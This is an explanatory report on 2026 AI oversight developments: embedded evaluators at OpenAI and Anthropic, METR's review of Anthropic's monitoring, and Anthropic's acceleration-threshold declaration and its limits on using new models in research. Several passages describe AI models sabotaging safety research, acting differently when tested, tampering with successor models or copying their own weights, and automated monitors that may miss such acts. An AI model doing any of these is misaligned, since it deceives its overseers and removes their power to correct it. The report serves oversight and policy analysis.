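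The terms for publishing are closer to Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of its own terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. This rule could still keep the most useful evidence out of Apollo's reports, because staff often learn about a problem before anyone writes it down.

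Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the four organisations were good choices, but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. He compared Goodfire's role to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a different and much easier promise in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

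The advantage of a narrow assignment is that a team with four months to test four specific claims will probably produce a clear answer to each. But the team may miss problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement, and employee-like access is most useful for finding those.

### What evaluators can find and what they cannot stop

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model used inside a company could also tamper with its successor long before the public sees either, and some models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. Much of the risk also depends on company practices, such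 as whether monitors cover every place the company uses a model and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator. The argument is still sound, since testing a finished model can't show how a company responds to alarms.

In a review dated 20 October, METR assessed the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. It did not think the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. According to 春夏冬, the unpublished version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After seeing them, METR concluded that the monitoring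 was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two ways for a model to sabotage safety research were more likely.

That is the kind of loss of oversight the June essay warned about, in which a company believes it is watching its models more closely than it is. METR recommended testing the whole monitoring system by trying to get past it. The reviewers had worked under older terms, without employee-like access and with Anthropic holding a veto. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to make cuts. The discovery therefore shows the value of reading private documents, but the extra value of working inside the company had not yet been shown.

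Six people also can't read everything, since September's 30,000 code changes a day would come to 5,000 each. They will have to look at samples or use AI to search, and if they use Claude, they may share the blind spots of Anthropic's automated reviewers. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed might be a better use of their time, since the suggested trial would take a team of six only about four weeks.

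Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and they answer part of the complaint by letting evaluators publish without approval. The objection about authority still stands. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change what it is doing. If METR saw a dangerous training run, it could warn Anthropic and later the public, but it could not stop the run.

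Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" assumes there is something definite to check, such as a company's accounts. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good results on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. In Cotra's view, the field can't develop proper standards if it has to rely on judgements whose evidence is hidden. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's approach, which gives a few evaluators the evidence and everyone else mainly their conclusions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

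In a slowdown, the evaluators would probably be most useful for checking simple facts, such as whether Anthropic had delayed a training run or cut the computing power it gave to agents. They could do this even while experts disagreed about how to measure alignment. But a rival deciding whether to slow down too would need confirmation from someone it trusted, and would have to let similar evaluators into its own offices.

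### The October changes to the Roadmap

On 19 October, Anthropic revised its Frontier Safety Roadmap to add the pace of development as a subject for policy. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company now thought that rules against deploying dangerous models might not be enough without rules on the pace of research. Amodei's June proposal for regulation had concentrated on releases and left out the pace of research.

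| Goal | What happened | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside bounty hunters do | Met on 6 October, then removed from the list | 1 January 2027 |
| An alignment goal | Retired in October | Not applicable |
| Propose how governments should support embedded evaluators | Added | 15 December 2026 |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development | Added | 15 January 2027 |

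Anthropic met the first goal almost three months early. Anthropic says it built an automated system to search for ways around its safeguards and compared the results with what outsiders had found between April and September in its bounty programmes on biological weapons. This is a real achievement, though Anthropic both set and graded the test. The goal also concerns people misusing models, so meeting it does little for oversight of models that do research.

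The May Roadmap set "eyes on everything" records of development work as a goal for 1 January 2027. These records would make the six-person METR team far more effective, because its members could look back at any decision they found suspicious instead of having to be in the meeting where it was made. The records would also let outsiders check whether the AI searching them had missed something.

The proposal on evaluators is due to cover their funding, access and independence, which critics had found to be the arrangement's weakest points. The framework on pace could supply what Favaro and Clark left out in June, including what should trigger a slowdown and who should decide when it ends. But Anthropic has only said that it plans to publish the framework, and it kept the option of explaining instead why it decided not to.

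## Anthropic declares its acceleration threshold met, November 2026

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's policy sets the acceleration threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so by its own account Anthropic had not reached it. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had. Between the two statements, METR spent eleven weeks inside the company measuring the speedup, the closest outside check so far on the June essay's claim that AI was accelerating AI development.

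### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to reveal a speedup early, implied an acceleration of 1.97.

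At 1.97 times the old pace, two years of progress take a year and about six days, so Anthropic's public statement was true but not very informative. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more useful to readers, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In its review of the report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The two organisations were fairly close on the facts but disagreed more about what the public should have been told.

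Anthropic also had to judge what had caused the speedup, because a speedup counts toward the threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the acceleration in 2025, but believed its models were a key reason the faster pace had continued.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

In a wider assessment, published on 5 November along with the review, METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. One of the four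 authors, Nate Rush, had doubted in July that any single measure could show what was happening.

The data covered unreleased models and included Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR mostly had to work with Anthropic's own measurements.

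Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using their models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. In this case it spent most of the free tokens on analysing data. The tokens have some value, but METR probably depends more on access, which Anthropic controls and METR needs for its next assessment.

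METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade automatically. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its staff did not all agree.

### How the index measures progress

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. No single benchmark could show the trend over several years, because early models fail almost every question on hard benchmarks and later models answer almost every question correctly on easy ones.

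The index gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that the expected result is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *α* is how steeply scores rise as models improve. If *α* were 0.1, for example, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty would score 73%, one 30 points above would score 95%, and one 50 points above would score 99%. The last two models are as far apart in ability as the first two, but their scores barely differ, so the index needs harder benchmarks to tell them apart. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic mixes public benchmarks with its own and that a model doesn't have to take every test.

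The index's units are arbitrary. On the public version, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from those. On Anthropic's version, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. Dividing the later rate by the earlier one gives METR's figure of 1.9, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Changing the units would not affect that ratio. But twice as many points means twice as much progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down, and nobody has an independent way to check that.

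METR's choice of baseline makes the result more impressive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely within this faster period, and the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier speedup. But Epoch AI links that earlier speedup to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The rate of progress can therefore nearly double because researchers have found a better way to train models, without AI doing much of the research.

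### How robust the doubling is

The result depends quite heavily on which models the analysis includes and what shape of trend it allows.

| What goes into the trend | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Models up to Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including newer unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
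| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A one-time jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63 |

METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's models may have trailed the best ones in 2025, in which case some of its later gains came from catching up and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would have inflated the old scores and hidden part of a real acceleration.

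The last row comes from an outsider, dprkay (2026), who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's published chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain the data, but a jump combined with a milder acceleration fitted well. If Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year for six months, then jumped, then gained 24.5 a year for six months, the jump would have to supply about nine of the year's 29 points. On these rough numbers, one exceptional model could account for a good part of the apparent doubling.

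dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models shared dates with public ones and scored within two points of them. They look like different versions of the same models. If so, the chart contains less independent evidence than the number of points on it suggests.

Still, every estimate in the table is above 1. The evidence for some acceleration on benchmarks is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling, and the threshold lies in the middle of the uncertain range.

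METR could not tell how far the result extends to messy work, where the goal is unclear and the answer can't be graded automatically. Claude's main weakness in June was choosing a research direction, which is messy work. A benchmark of well-specified tasks can't show whether Claude had improved at it.

### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Anthropic had said something similar in August.

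The 80% figure affects whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic had about doubled its old pace, but Anthropic's policy also requires twice the pace it would expect now without significant help from AI. If the old pace was 1, the new pace was 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 without AI. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 / 1.2), which is somewhat short of the requirement. These figures use METR's central estimates, which are too rough to settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

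The speedup came mostly from AI helping researchers, which is AI-assisted acceleration rather than recursive self-improvement. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life", meaning early hints that AI might soon make such contributions.

METR saw no clear shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress accelerating further in the next twelve months. Several sceptics had expected such shortages in their responses to the June essay, so this finding counts against their view. The finding is not very secure, because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the project and said it might have missed some.

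### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so readers can't examine it. They also can't see METR's reasons for thinking AI is causing most of the current acceleration, or the forecasts for future models. METR found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out.

Outsiders can therefore check fairly little. The index scores are public, so anyone can refit the trend, as dprkay did, and anyone can test the released models. But only METR and Anthropic can judge how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and without that judgement a rise in benchmark scores is not evidence about AI building AI. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

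The redactions hide the strongest evidence METR had, but they also hide the reasons some of its staff disagreed, so the hidden evidence does not simply make the case stronger. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks. On 26 October it filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which it had to disclose the risks of the business to investors. It amended the prospectus twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compared the passage on acceleration across versions.

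| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

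The change on 2 November may be the most important for human oversight, though it is easy to overlook. Anthropic was now admitting that it had missed an acceleration in its own development as it happened, not just that it might miss one. Favaro and Clark had warned in June that people might not know which path they were on in a future where AI systems build their successors. Anthropic's researchers had already failed to recognise a change of pace while people still directed the work.

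By the last version, Anthropic had removed the line saying it had not designated any current model. The company said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A member of the public who followed Anthropic's safety pages but didn't read share prospectuses would not have known about the declaration.

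Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the determination in the prospectus as soon as the company made it, because American law makes a company liable if it misleads investors there. The same law encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, which is a reason not to read too much into the vaguer warnings. The statement that Anthropic had met the threshold is different because it reports a decision.

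Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original version of the prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals otherwise. In June, Favaro and Clark had used the same phrase for a stage that the world might want to delay. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, which agrees with what the company had said all year.

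Anthropic qualified the plan by telling investors that it might require human approval for some research decisions, and that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successors without meaningful supervision. In the same document, it warned that supervision was getting harder.

### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated 9 November, the day before the final amendment. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, the other way to meet the threshold.

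The two statements are compatible. Anthropic was judging one finished model in the system card and the direction of its research in the prospectus. Under its policy, an expected doubling of the pace of progress is enough to meet the threshold. A company could reasonably say that none of its existing models had doubled that pace and that the next one would.

Allowing for expectation makes sense because benchmarks reveal a speedup late. Suppose a company's pace doubles overnight, and it measures the pace as an average over the past year. It will measure 1.25 times the old pace after three months, 1.5 times after six months, and double only after a full year. The delay is even longer because months pass between a piece of research and the release of a model that uses it. A company that waited for the measured pace to double could build several models by the faster process before it applied the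 safeguards meant for that process.

In September, Favaro and Phillie Wright published Anthropic's ratings of how much Claude did in 378 kinds of research and development task. Claude led 1% of the work in March, 12% in May and 26% in August, and no task was fully automated. The mid-July models that METR reviewed must have come largely from research done when Claude led a much smaller share of the work than in August. Any effect that August's level of automation had on progress would appear only in later models.

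Nobody outside Anthropic can test this expectation. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The material it removed from METR's report includes forecasts that would help with such a test. Readers could at least dispute the estimate of "less than a factor of 2", because METR had seen the figures behind it.

Declaring the threshold met too early, however, is a more cautious mistake than declaring it too late. If Anthropic was wrong, it would take on some safety work and reporting sooner than its policy required. Crossing the threshold doesn't trigger a pause, so an early declaration places little burden on the company, and the declaration by itself did little to slow the research.

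### What people could still see

Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude sped up the company's work, and that people might find those processes difficult to understand and control. According to the September measurements, which Globaia summarises, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month.

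One automated monitor checks each action before it runs and blocks about one in 47,000. It is meant to prevent sudden, irreversible harm, such as an agent copying a model's weights, and people review every blocked action within a week. Another monitor checks the transcripts afterwards for slower problems, including signs of misalignment. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two per thousand. Classifiers then sort these by seriousness, and about 50 a week go to a person.

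By that count, people read perhaps one transcript in every one or two million. Human oversight of this work now depends almost entirely on whether the automated filters pick the right 50 for people to read, though most of the others are presumably harmless and nobody could read them all. This dependence is serious because METR had concluded in October that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public Risk Report suggested.

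Anthropic also found that in one week of July, safety work got 6% of its computing power for research and development, and 12% of the computing power used by AI doing research. These are low estimates, because Anthropic classified work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. They also cover only a single week, so they can't show a trend.

METR was going to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, but the company dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached any conclusions. This was a missed opportunity, because figures on how compute is divided could help outsiders confirm a slowdown.

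### Whether the acceleration will compound

Four days before Anthropic declared the threshold met, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thought the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

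Her argument is that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers. It goes in three steps:

1. AI speeds up the search for more efficient methods but not the growth of training compute, so the methods must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power stays the same, the researchers' speedup has to be the square of the speedup in methods. That gives 4 to 9 times.
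3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, the researchers need a still larger speedup, perhaps about 10 times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times with internal models, compared with a median of four in the March poll that the June essay cited. The new figure is close to the speedup of 10 times that Cotra estimates would double the pace of progress. This agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because METR (2026) had warned in May that people give poorly calibrated answers to this sort of question. Kwa (2026), also at METR, had estimated in July that a speedup of about 3.5 times would be enough. The two colleagues use similar economic models, but their estimates differ by a factor of three, mainly because the results depend so much on how far experiments and harder ideas hold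 researchers back.

Better models speed up the researchers, who then produce better models sooner. If this feedback continues, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. It may not continue, since according to her third step each further gain needs more work than the one before.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, put METR's findings into its forecasting model. Three months earlier, even its most bullish author had given less than a 4% chance of a pace this fast. Now all six authors expected an AI that does research better than the best people in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their model projected about two years of normal progress in 2027 if the current pace held, and four to five if it compounded. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and called for an urgent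 pause or a substantial slowdown.

Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, who write at Scheme, replied that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-feeding loop does. If the jump came from one bigger training run, and the underlying speedup was 1.2 to 1.5 times, they would expect superintelligence around 2030. METR's finding about training compute counts against a bigger training run as the cause, but the data do not rule out a jump with some other cause. Data from a few more models should help distinguish a jump from a loop, because the later trend would be flatter after a jump and steeper with a loop.

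In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was mostly surprised that others were surprised. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb Kwa had used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz argued that people inside the companies had been saying for months how fast progress was, and that outsiders should have believed them.

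That is a fair criticism of forecasters, but a company about to sell shares has its own reasons to describe its progress as rapid. METR's work was valuable because readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone. Mowshowitz praised the company for letting METR in and accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report. He also thought Congress should obtain the full version, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic said it had removed the evidence to keep it from rival developers, and a subpoena would let legislators see it without giving those rivals access.

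The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, responded with a statement condemning a race to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had not said in its declaration whether it would change how it used Claude in its own research.

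## The first limits on AI improving AI, from 30 November 2026

Twenty days after declaring its acceleration threshold met, Anthropic announced a small limit on its use of Claude in research. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also announced a delay in training the company's next model and proposed five principles for American legislation. The essay proposes much stronger legal requirements than Anthropic has so far adopted for itself.

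### Five principles for a law

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the five principles. Under such a law:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would also test and audit frontier models.
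3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Beyond certain capability thresholds, models could not go into training or use unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use, as well as commercial releases, when a model poses an unacceptable risk. This closes the largest gap in his June proposal, which covered only releases. He wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

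Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he supports the power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state law only on the specific things it covers. He calls liability vital but insufficient, because companies' incentives would still be misaligned. A company can't pay more than it is worth, for instance,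 so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a catastrophe that would cost far more.

### How a waiting period would work

In September, Amodei used "recursive self-improvement" for almost any use of AI to develop AI. He now describes a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to write code for filtering data and to make the calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without people intervening in the process or understanding it. Amodei calls this "full RSI", and it is what Favaro and Clark meant by recursive self-improvement. He says AI can't do it yet but might soon, and that any company would be unwise to allow it.

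A rule that banned particular tasks would have to separate dangerous research from ordinary engineering, which is difficult because much of the work of building a model looks like ordinary engineering. A waiting period avoids this problem by limiting when a company may use a model, whatever the task. Amodei suggests that the law start with 60 to 90 days for any model with significantly greater capabilities, and let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially.

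Suppose a company has trained model B with a lot of help from model A. During the wait, people and model A can keep working on model C, but model B can't. Staff and outside evaluators have that time to test B, watch how it behaves on other work and fix any problems they find. After the wait, B may join the work on C. However fast the research becomes, people get a minimum amount of time with each model before it influences the next one.

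A fixed wait also weakens the pressure to cut human review, because model B can't start any sooner if a company finishes the checks early.

Two weeks is short for this purpose. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to assess the company's acceleration, and SecureBio's questions about a single section of a Risk Report took two months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow reviews like these, while 14 days would mostly allow automated tests and a brief review by people who already know the company. The promise also includes no test that a model must pass before day 15.

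The promise's wording also leaves some room for interpretation. Anthropic would decide which models advance the frontier, and each of a series of small upgrades might not qualify. A company that keeps training a model after starting to use it could argue about when the 14 days began. The promise also restricts only research aimed at improving capabilities, though many experiments help both capabilities and safety. When Anthropic measured its use of computing power in July, it counted work that mixed the two evenly as capabilities research. Applying the same rule here would make the wait much harder to get around.

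### How much time 14 days adds

The mathematician Olle Häggström made the simplest estimate of the delay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from being unable to stop its AI, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. He calls even this optimistic, because it might take fewer than six generations and the estimate assumes that research stops during each wait.

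Research won't stand still, because the older model can carry on. The wait costs only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days delays the next generation by:

delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

When the new model doubles the speed of research, the old one needs 14 days for work the new one could do in seven, so the wait delays research by seven days. The table shows the total delay over several generations, assuming each one brings the same gain in speed and takes longer to develop than the wait lasts.

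| Generations | 14 days, research stops | 14 days, new model doubles the speed | 14 days, new model is 25% faster | 60–90 days, new model doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 30–45 days |
| 3 | 42 days | 21 days | 8 days | 90–135 days |
| 6 | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days | 180–270 days |
| 10 | 140 days | 70 days | 28 days | 300–450 days |

Lifland used a more detailed forecasting model and got results of a similar size. If Anthropic kept a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he also assumed, generously, that the rule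 began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

The wait slows research more when generations are short. Losing seven days adds 4% to a generation that takes 180 days, but 23% if AI has cut that to 30 days. The burden is therefore light at today's pace and grows as the process speeds up, which is when people would most need the time.

### The training delay and the release pause

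Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, before the company trains it to be useful and well behaved. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided that its alignment and its security for model weights needed to be better for the next generation. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

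Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could therefore set Anthropic back significantly in the race, but it would slow AI progress much less, because Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods and use them when pretraining begins. In Lifland's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He estimates that the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up.

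Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked how anyone could tell a real delay from a normal gap in the schedule, while Anthropic was busy with the later training of other models. Another commenter replied that faking the delay after such a public announcement would probably provoke a whistleblower. The METR staff inside Anthropic could settle this much more easily than whether a model is aligned, by checking when the company had planned to start the run and what it used the chips for instead.

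*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause gives outsiders fewer chances to misuse a model and costs the company sales, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from using an unreleased model in its own research once the 14 days are over. A long pause could reduce oversight, because the public would know less about what the company's best models could do.

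*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November, rose on news of the delay. The rise makes it harder for a listed company to argue that its investors won't tolerate safety measures of this size, though one day's share price is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

### How this compares with the June condition

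In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. The November measures don't depend on what other developers do, so Anthropic went further than the essay had promised, though it took only small steps alone.

| Subject | What Anthropic did alone | What Amodei wants the law to do |
|---|---|---|
| Using new models in AI research | Wait 14 days, as an experiment | Require 60 to 90 days at first |
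| Training | Delay pretraining of one model by at least six weeks | Block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities |
| Release | Pause general release of new advanced models | Block any model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Outside scrutiny | Give METR staff employee-like access | Require embedded evaluators at every frontier company |

Amodei did not offer to adopt the longer wait alone. The June condition therefore still applies to this measure, the one that would slow Anthropic most. But a law would bind Anthropic's American rivals even if they didn't want to slow down, so Anthropic would no longer need their agreement.

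Amodei explains the smaller steps by what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition makes others copy it. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says this nearly always works once a few have done so. Mowshowitz likes the method but points out that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and that its rivals copy the racing too.

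Embedded evaluators are a good test of the theory. Within hours of the September essay, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's, which supports Amodei, but the agreements it reached two months later were much narrower. If waiting periods spread in the same way, rivals might adopt shorter ones or use looser definitions of which models count. Even so, legislators could build on a 14-day wait that several companies had tried.

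### Should Anthropic have stopped?

Häggström objects to the whole approach. After the September essay, he compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. Having seen the details, he thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do, so Anthropic should not make the longer wait depend on OpenAI.

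In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley makes an argument that Anthropic might recognise. Suppose the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then look unwise.

That depends on what the others do. As an invented extension of the example, suppose there is a chance *p* that Anthropic's stopping would lead everyone to stop, and that this would raise the odds of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping is then the better choice if:

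0.95*p* + 0.6 × (1 − *p*) > 0.8

This requires *p* to be above 57%, and few people would expect a single company to have that much influence. But if Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals, and its own chance is 65% instead of 80%, *p* only has to be above 14%. Much of the case against stopping therefore depends on Anthropic's belief that it is much safer than its competitors, which is hard for the company to judge impartially. Häggström would presumably also reject the 80%, since he expects Amodei's plan to end in disaster.

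Mowshowitz doubts that the risks are as manageable as Amodei says. Amodei writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz reads this as a belief that careful operations and moderate caution are enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks that even the best practices Anthropic wants others to copy are badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a law requiring every company to copy Anthropic would leave most of the danger in place.

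### Whether one country can slow down enough

Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, though he wants it longer. His main objection is that Amodei seems to think the United States could make the risks very small by slowing down on its own. Lifland thinks researchers need many more years to learn how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

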